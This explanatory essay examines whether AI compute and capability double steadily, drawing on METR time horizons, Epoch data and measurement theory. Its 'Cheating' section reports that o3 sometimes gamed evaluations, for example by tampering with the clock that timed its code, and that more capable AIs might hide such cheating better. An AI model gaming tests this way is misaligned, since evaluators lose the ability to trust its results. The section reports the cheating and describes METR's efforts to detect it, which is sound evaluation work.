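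The two rules are hard to tell apart because production often grows exponentially too. If cumulative production grows at rate g, so that x = x₀ · e^(gt), Wright's law becomes

p = p₁ · x₀^(−w) · e^(−wgt)

which is Moore's law with m = wg. Suppose each doubling of production cuts the cost by 20%, and production doubles every two years. Both rules then say that the cost halves every 6.2 years. If production slows to a doubling every four years, Moore's law still predicts 6.2 years, but Wright's law predicts 12.4.

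Production changes abruptly in wars, which helps to separate the effects of experience and time on costs. Singh, Triulzi and Magee (2020), in *Technological improvement rate estimates for all technologies*, cite a study of American military production in the Second World War in which growing experience and the passage of time contributed about equally to falling costs. This suggests that if production of a technology stopped growing, its cost would keep falling, but more slowly.

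### How fast and how steadily most technologies improve

Farmer and Lafond collected cost records for 66 technologies and found a statistically significant improvement in 53. The other 13 included crude oil, petrol, maize and nuclear electricity, which had become more expensive. The table lists some of the 53.

| Technology | Years of data | Average fall in cost per year | Time for cost to halve |
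|---|---|---|---|
| DNA sequencing | 13 | 57% | 10 months |
| Hard disks | 20 | 44% | 1.2 years |
| Transistors | 38 | 39% | 1.4 years |
| Solar panels | 34 | 10% | 7 years |
| Polystyrene | 26 | 6% | 12 years |
| Danish wind turbines | 20 | 4% | 17 years |
| Electric cookers | 22 | 2% | 35 years |

These averages hide a lot of variation from year to year. Farmer and Lafond model the logarithm of cost as a random walk with drift: each year it changes by the average amount plus a random shock. The next year starts from wherever the cost ended up, so nothing pulls it back to the old trend line. For a forecast τ years ahead based on m years of data, the expected squared error grows in proportion to

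τ + τ²/m

The first term comes from shocks adding up, and the second from estimating the average rate with limited data. With five years of data, the typical forecast error ten years ahead is five times the error one year ahead.

For solar panels, which cost $0.82 per watt in 2013, their model gives a central forecast of about $0.15 for 2030, with a 95% range of $0.02 to about $1.20 (all in 2013 dollars). Panels already sold for around $0.10 per watt in 2024, so prices fell much faster than the central forecast but stayed within the range.

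Technologies that improved faster were also more erratic. On average, the typical yearly shock was about three-quarters as large as the yearly improvement, so a growth rate estimated from five years of data can easily be wrong by a third. Many AI trends are no older than that, so their estimated growth rates may be similarly unreliable.

Farmer and Lafond used whatever records they could find, and people tend to keep records of technologies that interest them. Singh and colleagues tried to cover nearly everything by sorting about five million US patents into 1,757 technologies. They estimated each technology's rate of improvement from how central its patents were in the patent citation network, a measure they had calibrated on 30 technologies with known rates.

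By this estimate, 83% of technologies improve by less than 25% a year, so they take about three years or more to double in performance. More than 60% improve at less than half that rate. Only 201 improve faster than the 36.5% a year that Singh and colleagues give for computer chips, and more than half of those are in computing and communications. The slowest, mechanical hair removal and skin treatment, improves by 1.9% a year and would take 36 years to double.

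The estimates for software are the least certain because researchers have rarely measured its performance over long periods, which left few known rates for calibrating the estimates. The overall distribution is still convincing because it resembles the one Farmer and Lafond found in actual costs. Fast doubling is unusual, and a doubling-time argument about a technology needs evidence from that technology.

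Technologies that improve steadily on average can still jump occasionally. AI Impacts searched the history of technology for such jumps and found ten that clearly delivered more than a century of progress at the previous rate in one step, along with 53 smaller or less certain cases. The ten include the first nuclear weapons, for energy released per kilogram of explosive, and the steamship *Great Eastern*, finished in 1858, for ship size. AI Impacts was deliberately looking for jumps, so its count doesn't show how often to expect one.

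### What Moore's law has doubled

Moore's forecast was about the most economical chip, but people now usually apply the law to the largest number of transistors on any chip. Intel's first microprocessor had 2,300 in 1971, and Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip had 208 billion in 2024. That is 26.4 doublings in 53 years, or one every two years. (Blackwell is really two pieces of silicon joined together. Counting only one of them gives 2.1 years.)

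The pace was less even in between. In 2015 Intel's chief executive, Brian Krzanich, said that each doubling was taking the company about two and a half years. At that rate, growth over a decade is 16-fold, compared with 32-fold when each doubling takes two years.

The name "Moore's law" is also used for trends with other doubling or halving times. The price of a transistor halved every 1.4 years in Farmer and Lafond's data, and the popular figure of 18 months refers to the doubling of computing speed. Farmer and Lafond add that studies of computing over longer periods find faster-than-exponential growth, so a constant doubling time may be a good approximation only for about 50 years or less.

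The effort behind Moore's law has not been constant either. Thorstad's figure of an eighteenfold fall in chip research productivity comes from *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by the economist Nicholas Bloom and three colleagues. At 2014 productivity, a research force the size of the one in the early 1970s would have needed 36 years per doubling instead of two.

This supports the idea behind Wright's law that progress depends on effort as well as time. But Singh and colleagues cite earlier work by Magee in which technologies kept improving exponentially even when the number of new patents, a rough measure of research effort, did not grow exponentially.

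### AI compute in late 2026

Several quantities go by the name "AI compute", and they have different doubling times.

| Quantity | Period | Growth per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compute used to train notable models | since 2010 | 4.3 times | 5.7 months |
| Compute used to train leading language models | since 2020 | 5 times | 5.2 months |
| Computing power of AI chips sold each quarter | 2023 | about 6 times | 4.6 months |
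| Same | from 2022 to 2025 | 3.3 times | 7 months |
| Same | since 2024 | 2.5 times | 9 months |
| Total computing power of all AI chips sold to date | year to mid-2026 | 2.6 times | 8.7 months |
| Capacity of those chips to run AI agents | year to mid-2026 | 4.6 times | 5.5 months |

The first row is from Our World in Data, which uses Epoch AI's database of models. Before deep learning took off around 2010, training compute grew much more slowly, doubling about every 21 months, according to Human Progress. A single growth rate fitted to the whole period since 1950 would overstate growth before then and understate it afterward.

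It is unclear whether the fast trend has continued. Grok 4, released in July 2025, once had the largest known training run, at about 5 × 10²⁶ calculations by Epoch AI's estimate. GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, now has the largest, at about 9.4 × 10²⁶. That is less than twice as much after 14 months, whereas growth of five times a year would have given 6.5 times as much. But about half of the notable models have no estimate, including many of the newest leading ones, so there may have been larger runs.

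Estimates of growth in chip sales depend heavily on the start date. Emberson's *Global AI computing capacity doubles every 7 months, Epoch research finds* describes fitting the 3.3-fold annual trend to quarterly sales from 2022 onwards. That period includes the surge of 2023, when companies rushed to buy Nvidia's new H100 chips after the release of ChatGPT and GPT-4. A newer Epoch AI estimate starts in 2024, after most of the surge, and finds 2.5-fold growth a year. Over four years, the older rate would multiply sales by 119 and the newer one by 39. Growth may have slowed further since 2024, but the evidence is not statistically significant and may only reflect a lull before Nvidia's next generation of chips.

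Total capacity includes chips sold in earlier quarters, though headlines often use "capacity" to mean quarterly sales. At 2.6-fold growth a year, more than 60% of all the AI computing power ever sold is less than a year old. Even if sales stayed at their current level, the total would rise by about 90% in the first year, 50% in the second and 30% in the third. The total would then grow linearly, but the slowdown would take a year or two to become obvious.

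Capacity for running agents has grown fastest recently. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that it grew 4.6-fold, against 2.6-fold for raw computing power. Much of the difference arises because newer chips run agents better than their calculation speed alone would suggest. Epoch expects this growth to slow. Capacity may still fall short of demand, which appeared to be growing much faster in a May 2026 analysis listed in Epoch AI's *AI scaling*.

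### What drives the growth, and how long it can last

Companies get more AI compute by spending more and buying better chips, and they can put more of it into a single model by training for longer.

The first two explain most of the growth in chip sales. The large cloud companies have been increasing their capital spending by about 70% a year, and Epoch AI estimates that the performance of AI chips per dollar rose by about 49% a year between 2023 and 2025. Multiplying the two gives 1.7 × 1.49 ≈ 2.5, the growth rate of sales since 2024. If spending stopped rising and chips kept improving at this rate, the doubling time of sales would lengthen from nine months to 21.

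Chips have improved in spurts, however. Performance per dollar was nearly flat until mid-2024, then roughly doubled in a year as buyers switched to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The longer record looks steadier. One of Nvidia's 2025 chips delivers about 37 times as much performance per dollar as its leading 2016 chip, a doubling every 1.7 years, which matches the recent average.

The cost of using AI has fallen much faster than the cost of buying the chips. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports that the cost of a fixed level of AI performance has fallen about 13-fold a year for three years, four times as fast as the cost of DNA sequencing. Chips have improved by 49% a year, which explains only a small part of this drop. Most of the rest must come from more efficient models and software.

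Spending growth will be the hardest to sustain. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts AI capital spending at close to $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. Another four years of 70% annual growth would take it above $8 trillion, around 7% of today's world output. That seems possible only if AI brings in enormous revenue by then.

Electricity is a similar constraint. *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (Pilz, Sanders and colleagues, 2025) studied 500 systems from 2019 to 2025 and found that performance doubled every nine months, while cost and power use doubled every year. The largest system in March 2025, xAI's Colossus, used 300 megawatts, the same amount of power as 250,000 households. If power use kept doubling every year, the largest system would use 9,600 megawatts by 2030, the same amount as 8 million households.

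Longer training runs will stop contributing sooner. The time that developers spend training leading language models has grown about 1.4-fold a year since 2020, but beyond a certain length it is better to start later with better chips and methods. Suppose a model has to be ready by a fixed date, training takes T years, and chips and methods together improve at rate r. If the developer cannot upgrade partway through, the useful training is proportional to

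T · e^(−rT)

which is largest when T = 1/r. Epoch AI estimates that methods improve 3-fold a year and chips 1.35-fold. That makes r = ln(3 × 1.35) ≈ 1.4, and the best length about 8.6 months. On current trends, leading models will reach this limit around 2027. If everything else stayed the same, growth in training compute would then fall from 5-fold to about 3.6-fold a year, and its doubling time would rise from 5.2 months to 6.5.

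The leading AI companies can outpace the industry for a while by taking a larger share of its chips. OpenAI's computing power roughly quadrupled in both 2024 and 2025, and OpenAI and Anthropic together used perhaps 15–20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. If they started from 20% and kept quadrupling their compute each year while the world total grew 2.6-fold a year, they would hold 80% in a little over three years. After that, their growth would have to slow to the industry's rate unless the whole industry sped up. According to the Epoch analysis, sustaining fourfold growth would then require capital spending to more than double every year, which would be feasible only if AI dramatically accelerated the economy.

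### How a compute slowdown would affect time horizons

Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, convert slower compute growth into later dates for METR's time horizon, the length of task an AI can complete. In their model, the horizon depends on training compute multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms. Researchers improve the algorithms by running experiments, which also need compute. If training and experiments each keep a constant share of the total, then in the long run

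growth rate of horizon = ε · (1 + a) · growth rate of compute

Here ε is the percentage by which the horizon rises when training compute rises by 1% and the algorithms stay the same, and a is the growth in algorithmic efficiency for each unit of growth in experimental compute. Whitfill and colleagues estimate ε at about 0.45 and use 0.95 for a. That makes ε(1 + a) about 0.9, so horizons grow nearly as fast as compute. If compute growth halves, horizon growth halves too, and a doubling time of seven months becomes 14. If the calculation includes human researchers, whose numbers might keep growing, horizon growth falls by about 45% instead of 50%.

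A slowdown delays distant thresholds more than near ones. Suppose horizons double every seven months for two years and every 14 months after that. A threshold three doublings away is still reached on time, after 21 months, but one five doublings away is reached 11 months late, and one ten doublings away nearly four years late.

Whitfill and colleagues applied the model to OpenAI's own spending projections, in which compute growth slows from about 2028. An AI with a 50% chance of completing month-long tasks then arrives in 2033 instead of 2029. For an 80% chance of success, the delay is seven years. If additional compute also brings diminishing returns, even an AI with a 50% chance of completing week-long tasks is delayed by seven years instead of two.

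One part of the model was tested on two families of open language models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5, whose members had similar training methods but different amounts of compute. On log scales, time horizon rose with compute in roughly a straight line, as the model requires, although it flattened somewhat at the top. The test is limited because most of the horizons were inferred from other benchmarks, and it doesn't show whether slower compute growth would also slow improvements in algorithms.

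The model also rules out a software-only takeoff by assuming that experiments, rather than researchers, limit progress. If AI researchers could find better algorithms without more experiments, a compute slowdown would matter much less.

Events since then suggest that the link between compute and horizons is looser than the model implies. By November 2026 horizons were doubling every 3.6 months instead of every seven. For compute to explain this, it would have had to double almost twice as often too, for example by growing about 17-fold a year instead of 4.3-fold. None of the series above shows an acceleration close to that, and METR had already rejected faster growth in training compute as the explanation for Anthropic's speed-up.

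If the faster pace came from a one-time improvement in training methods, slower compute growth could still delay later milestones as the model predicts. But GPT-6 Astra's horizon is already about 40 hours, two doublings short of a working month. Even at the old rate of seven months per doubling, AI would reach month-long tasks in early 2028, about when OpenAI's projections showed compute growth starting to slow.

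## Has AI capability doubled at a steady rate?

AI capability has no natural unit, unlike chips or dollars, which can be counted. METR's time horizon measures it by the length of the tasks AI can complete, in human working time, and is the main evidence that AI capability doubles at all. Horizons have grown roughly exponentially since 2019, but METR's estimate of the doubling time has fallen from about seven months to under four, so the rate has not been steady over the whole period.

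### How METR calculates a time horizon

METR chose task length as its measure because AI agents often seemed to have the skills for each step of a job but struggled to string many steps together. In early 2025 the best models almost always completed tasks that take people less than four minutes, but succeeded less than 10% of the time on tasks that take more than about four hours.

The method has five steps:

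1. METR collects tasks with a clear right answer. Its January 2026 set has 228, mostly in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. The shortest take a person a few seconds, and 31 take eight hours or more.
2. Professionals with about five years' experience attempt the tasks against the clock, generally with the same instructions and tools as the AI. METR takes the geometric mean of the successful times, so if one person needs an hour and another needs four, the task counts as two hours long.
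3. The AI attempts each task six times, and a program marks each attempt as a success or a failure.
4. METR fits a logistic curve that relates the AI's chance of success to the logarithm of the human time. The time at which this success curve crosses 50% is the AI's horizon.
5. METR plots the logarithm of each leading model's horizon against its release date and fits a straight line, whose slope gives the doubling time.

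Nguyen and Fithian write the success curve as

ln(p / (1 − p)) = α − β · log₂ t

where p is the chance of success, t is the human time, α is higher for more capable AIs, and β sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. Suppose the best fit for some AI is α = 4.2 and β = 0.6, with t in minutes. These invented values give a curve much like that of a leading model from mid-2025.

| Human time for the task | AI's chance of success |
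|---|---|
| 1 minute | 99% |
| 8 minutes | 92% |
| 32 minutes | 77% |
| 128 minutes | 50% |
| 8.5 hours | 23% |
| 34 hours | 8% |

At 50% success the left side of the equation is zero, so log₂ t = α/β = 7 and the horizon is 2⁷ = 128 minutes. At 80% success the left side is ln 4, which gives a horizon of 26 minutes.

Suppose a better model comes out seven months later, with α = 5.4 and the same β. Its horizon is 2⁹ = 512 minutes, so the horizon has doubled twice in seven months, or once every three and a half months. Each increase of 0.6 in α doubles the horizon, so if α rises by the same amount every year, the horizon grows exponentially.

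A 50% horizon describes a model's average success across tasks of that length, and its success rate on individual tasks can be very different. METR gives the example of GPT-5, whose horizon was 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

METR also tries to stop similar or repetitive tasks from distorting the result. Nine variations on one problem get only three times the weight of a single task. A thousand separate one-hour maths problems would count as one-hour tasks rather than as one thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could each solve one. The later steps of a long task must depend on the earlier ones, as in debugging a complex system where each repair exposes a new fault.

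### From seven months to under four

METR's March 2025 paper estimated that time horizons had doubled about every seven months for models released since 2019. It also noted that they might have doubled every three to five months in 2024, but according to *METR time horizons now 10x year*, a post on LessWrong, only six data points supported the faster rate.

More models soon made the speed-up easier to see. In August, *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (ryan_greenblatt, 2025) estimated doubling times of about 210 days historically, 185 days in 2024 and 135 days in 2025. Greenblatt had seen reasonable arguments for even faster progress, which might have meant an eight-hour horizon by then.

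METR revised its tasks in January 2026 and published several new estimates. The table includes the 95% confidence interval where METR gave one.

| Published | Models covered | Doubling time | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2025 | 2019 to early 2025 | about 7 months | 3.3 times |
| January 2026 | since 2019 | 196 days | 3.6 times |
| January 2026 | since 2023 | 131 days (107 to 161) | 6.9 times |
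| January 2026 | since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |
| November 2026 | old and new tasks together | about 3.6 months | 10 times |

The three January estimates overlap because all of them include models from 2024 and 2025. The estimated doubling time gets shorter as older models are excluded, whereas under a single steady exponential the three estimates would be about equal.

Some of the change came from the new tasks rather than the AIs. On the old tasks, the horizon was 8.5 minutes for a GPT-4 version from November 2023 and 289 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5, released two years later. On the new tasks, the horizons were 3.6 and 320 minutes, which shortens the doubling time between the two models from 4.8 months to 3.8. METR thinks the new set is better but probably has a slightly different mix of difficulty, and so a slightly different trend.

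Kinniment and colleagues published the next update on 20 November 2026. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than the original ones. Across the old and new tasks, horizons doubled about every 110 days. That is faster than the January estimate for models since 2023 but slower than the one for models since 2024.

### Did the rate change once, or is it still rising?

A single exponential now fits badly. The longest horizon in METR's January release was 5 hours 20 minutes, for Claude Opus 4.5, which came out in November 2025. About ten months later, GPT-6 Astra reached about 40 hours. Doubling every seven months would have given 14 hours by then.

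*METR time horizons now 10x year* instead describes a break in the trend around 2024, when growth rose from about threefold to about tenfold a year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5, tenfold annual growth predicts a time horizon of 36 hours for Astra. This is a fair test of the faster rate because the post appeared months before Astra, though METR later changed its tasks, which makes the comparison less exact.

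There is little sign so far that doubling times have kept shrinking since the break, as they would if progress were still accelerating. Between Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025 and Claude Opus 4.5 nine months later, the horizon rose from 60 minutes to 320, doubling every 3.7 months. Between Opus 4.5 and Astra, it doubled about every 3.4 months. Taking opposite ends of METR's confidence intervals for Sonnet and Opus would allow any doubling time from two to 13 months, so the 0.3-month difference is not evidence of acceleration.

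But the same uncertainty could hide a substantial acceleration. Suppose each doubling since Claude 3.7 Sonnet had taken 90% as long as the one before, and the horizon still reached 40 hours after 19 months. It would then have passed 320 minutes after ten months instead of nine. No one could detect a one-month difference in these data, yet doubling times that keep shrinking by 10% soon lead to explosive growth. The horizon data therefore only weakly favour a break followed by a roughly steady rate over continuing acceleration.

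In its original paper, METR found that an exponential fitted horizons from 2019 to March 2025 much better than a straight line or a hyperbola. That comparison covers only the start of the faster period. Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to later models, but Claude Opus 4.6 soon exceeded its ceiling.

Part of the apparent break could also come from measuring a task's difficulty by how long it takes humans. Nguyen and Fithian found that difficulty barely rises between 2-minute and 30-minute tasks, and the best models passed through that range between early 2023 and early 2025. A small improvement in skill would therefore have lengthened the models' horizons a great deal, which could make growth look faster from 2023 onwards even if the AIs weren't improving any faster.

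It can't explain the growth since then, from one hour to 40, because difficulty rises almost linearly with the logarithm of human time above 30 minutes. Nguyen and Fithian's estimates, which allow for the flat stretch, predict success on tasks left out of the fit better than METR's method does.

### Epoch's index and other benchmarks

Epoch AI's *Epoch Capabilities Index* (ECI) doesn't use human times, so it gives a useful check. Its statistical model treats an AI's score on a benchmark as

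score = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

where C is the AI's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and a sets how sharply scores rise with capability. A computer estimates all of these numbers together from the scores that are available.

For example, take two benchmarks with difficulties of 120 and 150, and let a be 0.1 for both. An AI with a capability of 130 would score 73% on the easier one and 12% on the harder one. An AI at 150 would score 95% and 50%. The easier test can barely distinguish between AIs above 150, but the harder one still works. Because some AIs have scores on both tests, Epoch can place old and new models on one scale even if they have no benchmark in common.

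Benchmark scores depend only on the difference between a model's capability (C) and a benchmark's difficulty (D), so Epoch has to choose where the scale starts and how large a point is. It sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150 on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). If each point lengthens the time horizon by the same factor, then gaining the same number of points each year makes horizons grow exponentially, and doubling the number of points gained per year halves the horizon's doubling time.

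Epoch found that the best score rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 points a year afterwards, which is nearly twice as fast. METR's doubling time also fell by about half, from seven months to 3.6. Because the two results agree, the speed-up is unlikely to be just an effect of METR's tasks or its human timings.

The cause of the break is less certain. OpenAI released its first reasoning model in September 2024, five months after Epoch's estimated date for the break, so reasoning models could explain it only if that date is somewhat too early. The date could be too early, because a new leading model arrives only every few months and a line that bends slightly later would fit the data almost as well.

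Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* reports a speed-up on three measures, all concentrated in programming and mathematics. Companies have worked especially hard on these subjects, which suit reinforcement learning because a computer can easily check the answers. Epoch found no similar speed-up on WeirdML V2, a set of unusual machine-learning problems that AIs solve without external tools. But that benchmark has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, which is too little to detect most changes in pace.

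In July 2025, METR calculated horizons for nine benchmarks, and the results also suggest that there is no single rate for all of AI. Horizons in software, mathematics contests and science questions were doubling every two to six months. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving software, measured by how long it drove before a person had to take over, had doubled only every 20 months. Horizons for operating a computer by looking at the screen were growing quickly, but were 40 to 100 times shorter than those for software and reasoning.

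The best evidence for a further acceleration is the recent speed-up at Anthropic. In the documents for its share offering, the company wrote that it "may imminently meet" its own threshold for dramatically accelerated progress. The threshold requires progress at twice the fastest rate that Anthropic sustained before AI contributed much to its research, and AI must be a plausible cause. Cotra thinks Anthropic has already met it. If the speed-up is real and spreads to other companies, the 2024 break will look like the first of two, but METR's time horizons show no second break so far.

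### Too few long tasks

The longest horizons are the least certain, because METR has few tasks long enough to measure them. Its estimate of 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6 had a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. That interval spans 3.6 doublings, or 13 months of progress at the November rate.

The interval is so wide because Opus 4.6 could solve most of the longest tasks. METR needs tasks that the AI usually fails in order to find where its success rate falls to 50%, and only a handful remained. In April, Lee (2026) warned in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the chart might soon be obsolete. In May, METR added a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks.

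METR has responded by adding longer tasks. In January it raised the number of tasks of eight hours or more from 14 to 31, which reduced the upper end of the interval for Claude Opus 4.5 from 4.4 times the central estimate to 2.3 times. The longer tasks in the November update should help again, but hiring several skilled people to spend weeks on each task is slow and expensive, so the newest AIs are likely to keep exceeding what the tests can measure.

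A wide interval for one model has less effect on the doubling time, which depends on many models over several years. It matters most when judging whether the rate has changed in the past few months.

### Whose working time?

For 29% of the January tasks, METR had no valid human timings and used an expert's estimate instead. Even a measured time can mislead, since METR averages only the successful attempts. If four people try a task and only the fastest finishes, the recorded time is that person's, not a typical professional's.

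ErnestScribbler tested how much these problems matter. Accounting for failed attempts lengthened horizons by 28–47%, and including the uncertainty in the human times widened the horizons' confidence intervals by 14%. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, or less than about 11 days at the November rate.

The analysis could not rule out that stronger programmers worked on the harder tasks. If they did, the recorded times for those tasks would be too short compared with the rest. METR would then have underestimated the newest models' horizons by more than the older ones', and the true growth would be faster than the chart shows.

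METR thinks its times are probably too long in another respect, because the people it hires are new to each task. A two-hour horizon is therefore closer to two hours of work by a new hire or freelancer than by an experienced employee.

### Cheating

AIs sometimes get a passing mark without doing the task. In 2025 METR reported that OpenAI's o3 had cheated in 39 of 128 attempts at a set of machine-learning research problems, but in only 8 of 1,087 attempts at METR's main set of software tasks. For example, when asked to make a program run faster, o3 sometimes interfered with the clock that timed it.

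METR now searches every evaluation for cheating, using language models, keyword searches and manual checks. Several people then review the suspicious attempts and correct the scores. Occasional undetected cheating would make a model's measured time horizon somewhat too long, but it would distort the trend only if it became more common or harder to spot in newer models. That is a reasonable worry, because a more capable AI should be better at hiding it. However, cheating would have to account for most recent successes on long tasks to produce the whole increase since 2024.

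### Clean problems and messy work

METR's tasks have complete instructions and an answer that a program can mark, but real jobs often have neither. Naam (2026) argues in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* that automatic marking biases benchmarks towards well-defined tasks, even within computer science, and that AI companies' internal data show much shorter time horizons.

METR had looked for this problem in its first study by rating how messy its longer tasks were, for example whether the AI had to deal with a changing environment. AIs did worse on the messier tasks, but they improved at a similar rate on the messier and less messy ones. This suggests that messiness lowers the horizon without slowing its growth, although even METR's messier tasks were tidy compared with most jobs.

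A later METR experiment used 18 real tasks from open-source software projects. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's code passed the projects' automatic tests 38% of the time, but none of it was ready to use without changes. It often lacked adequate documentation or tests of its own, or had other faults that the project's maintainers would have wanted fixed. The experiment covered only this model, from early 2025, so it doesn't show whether later models have narrowed the gap between passing tests and writing usable code.

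Nathan Witkin, in Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, objects to engineers and businesspeople sharing the chart to suggest that AI may soon replace a large proportion of knowledge workers. METR also rejects that conclusion. It says an eight-hour horizon does not mean that AI can automate all jobs, because the tasks cover few fields, suit people with little background knowledge, and are cleaner than most paid work. This reply defends the measurement but weakens many of the forecasts that rely on it. The AI Futures Project, for instance, has called the time horizon the best benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI.

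The more open-ended tasks in METR's November update begin to address this objection. Newsroom America reports that models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at designing new AI evaluations, and models from a year earlier "clearly below the bar". These ratings show improvement in judgement, but we can't calculate a doubling time from them because nobody knows how many doublings separate the two levels.

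## Is there a scale on which AI capability can double?

To say that AI capability has doubled, one needs a scale with equal units and a true zero, which a ranking of models from worse to better doesn't provide. Coast FM's *AI is developing so fast it is becoming hard to measure* (2026) said METR had found AI "getting twice as good" about every seven months, but METR had measured the length of tasks. An AI that can complete tasks twice as long isn't necessarily twice as capable.

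### Order, intervals and ratios

Temperature can be described on three kinds of scale. An ordinal scale gives only an order, such as cold, warm and hot. These could be numbered 1, 2 and 3 or equally well 1, 10 and 1,000, so the gaps between the numbers mean nothing. Celsius is an interval scale, which has equal units but an arbitrary zero, in this case the freezing point of water. Kelvin is a ratio scale because it starts at absolute zero, and "twice as hot" has a meaning only on a scale of this kind.

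Suppose someone reads an oven's temperature once a minute as it warms up.

| Minute | Celsius | Fahrenheit | Kelvin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 50 | 283 |
| 1 | 20 | 68 | 293 |
| 2 | 40 | 104 | 313 |

A temperature reading that doubles every minute in Celsius doesn't double every minute in Fahrenheit or kelvin, but on all three scales each minute's gain is twice the previous one's. An interval scale can therefore show that gains are growing exponentially, but not that the quantity itself is doubling. An ordinal scale can't show either, because any relabelling that keeps the order is equally valid. For example, taking base-2 logarithms turns 1, 2, 4 and 8 into the evenly spaced 0, 1, 2 and 3.

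A doubled benchmark score doesn't show that capability doubled, because the ratio depends on how the score is measured. On MMLU, an exam covering 57 subjects, GPT-3 scored 43.9% and GPT-4 scored 86.4%, according to the newsletter Understanding AI. The score nearly doubled, but measured from the 25% that random guessing earns, it more than tripled, and the share of wrong answers fell to a quarter of its earlier level. GPT-4.1 later reached only 90.2%, close to the maximum of about 93% that errors in the questions allow. This slowdown came from the test's ceiling and is no evidence about how fast the models were improving.

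### One set of models, two curves

In *General capability* (August 2026), Lewis argues that no existing measure of AI is an interval scale of capability, let alone a ratio scale. He starts from a contrast between two measures of the same progress. The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) rises in nearly a straight line, with one bend in 2024, while METR's time horizons rise more and more steeply.

The two pictures are compatible because the index is roughly a logarithm of the horizon. The best index score has risen by about 15 points a year since 2024, and at a doubling time of 3.6 months the horizon doubles 3.3 times a year. That makes about 4.5 points per doubling. The older rates, 8 points a year and a doubling every seven months, give nearly the same answer, 4.7. Starting from GPT-5's figures, the recent rates would produce this:

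| Years after GPT-5 | Index | Time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 150 | 2.3 hours |
| 1 | 165 | 23 hours |
| 2 | 180 | 230 hours |

The second year adds as many index points as the first, but ten times as many hours.

Lewis found a similar relation in METR's results, where each doubling of the time horizon corresponds to about 6 percentage points of score on the tasks. The reason is that if tasks were spread evenly over 16 doublings of human completion time, from two seconds to 36 hours, each doubling would contain about 6% of them. An AI whose horizon doubled would then gain roughly that share of the tasks.

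Treating hours as a literal measure of capability gives odd results. The 426-minute step from Claude Opus 4.5, with a time horizon of 293 minutes, to Claude Opus 4.6, with 719, would be larger than all the progress from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Measured in doublings, the same step is only 9% of the progress since GPT-2, which had a two-second horizon. On METR's score, it is worth about 8 percentage points.

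The Opus 4.6 estimate is uncertain, which weakens this example, and at an 80% success rate the step is only 40% as large as all earlier progress. But the problem doesn't depend on one model, because every doubling adds as much as all earlier growth combined, as on the chessboard. People accept this for transistors, which anyone can count. It seems wrong for capability because few users thought one version update mattered more than the invention of language models.

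The relative size of the jumps between GPT models depends heavily on the scale. Lewis calculated that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 30 times as large as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 when measured in minutes. It was about twice as large on an early version of Epoch's index, and many people felt that it was the smaller of the two steps.

Epoch's index isn't necessarily the right scale either. Epoch first scored GPT-5 at 2.7 and later at 150 after changing only the scale's zero point and unit, so a doubling of the score has no meaning. The gaps between models also depend partly on the formula that converts benchmark scores into index points. Epoch's logistic curve treats a rise from 50% to 73% as equal to one from 88% to 95%, whereas a straight-line formula would make the first rise about three times as large as the second. The two formulas explain almost the same share of the variation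 in the benchmark data (86.4% and 86.8%). Lewis considers this a minor problem for the overall trend. He is more worried that researchers design benchmarks to distinguish between current models, so the benchmarks change along with the models they measure.

Chess ratings avoid some of these problems because the odds of winning have a true zero, and being good at chess is nearly the same as winning games. Outside games, the odds of success don't measure ability as directly. If one person gets six out of ten questions right on a maths test and another gets four, the first has 2.25 times the odds of answering correctly, but nobody would call them 2.25 times better at maths.

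### Why horizons might grow exponentially

Lewis suggests that the exponential comes from people rather than from AI. In his account, the time a person needs rises exponentially with the difficulty of the task. With suitable units,

t = 2^(D − A)

where t is the time, D is the task's difficulty and A is the ability of the person METR timed. If an AI succeeds half the time at difficulty C, its time horizon is

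h = 2^(C − A)

An AI whose capability C rises by two units every year will then quadruple its horizon every year, even though C grows linearly.

Psychologists often use models of this form for the time people take on test questions. METR's data also fit such a model in one respect. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer than the maintainers of the same code, but few employers would say the maintainers were ten times more capable. On Lewis's account, a task has a length only relative to a particular kind of worker.

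Lewis's account doesn't explain why C should rise steadily from year to year. Nguyen and Fithian point out that METR's model doesn't use release dates, so the exponential trend over time is an empirical finding that the model didn't guarantee. Lewis disputes only which quantity the trend describes.

The account can be tested by having several groups of workers, from students to specialists, attempt the same tasks. If it is right, the groups' times should differ by a constant factor at every level of difficulty, so changing the group would move every horizon up or down without affecting the doubling time. But if a task that takes contractors ten times as long as another takes specialists only 6.3 times as long, the horizon would double every 4.5 months in specialists' time, compared with 3.6 months in contractors' time. The doubling time would then depend on whose times were used.

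A second test would separate hard tasks from merely long ones. Suppose a task has n steps and an AI gets each right with probability p, so it completes the task with probability pⁿ. At a 50% success rate, an AI that fails 1% of steps has a horizon of 69 steps, and one that fails 0.5% has a horizon of 138. In this case the doubling does reflect something about the AI, because its error rate has halved and error rates have a true zero. To run the test, METR could compare tasks that take people equally long, some with many easy steps and others with a few hard ones. If the number of steps predicts failure better than the difficulty of the hardest step, Lewis's explanation is probably wrong for these tasks.

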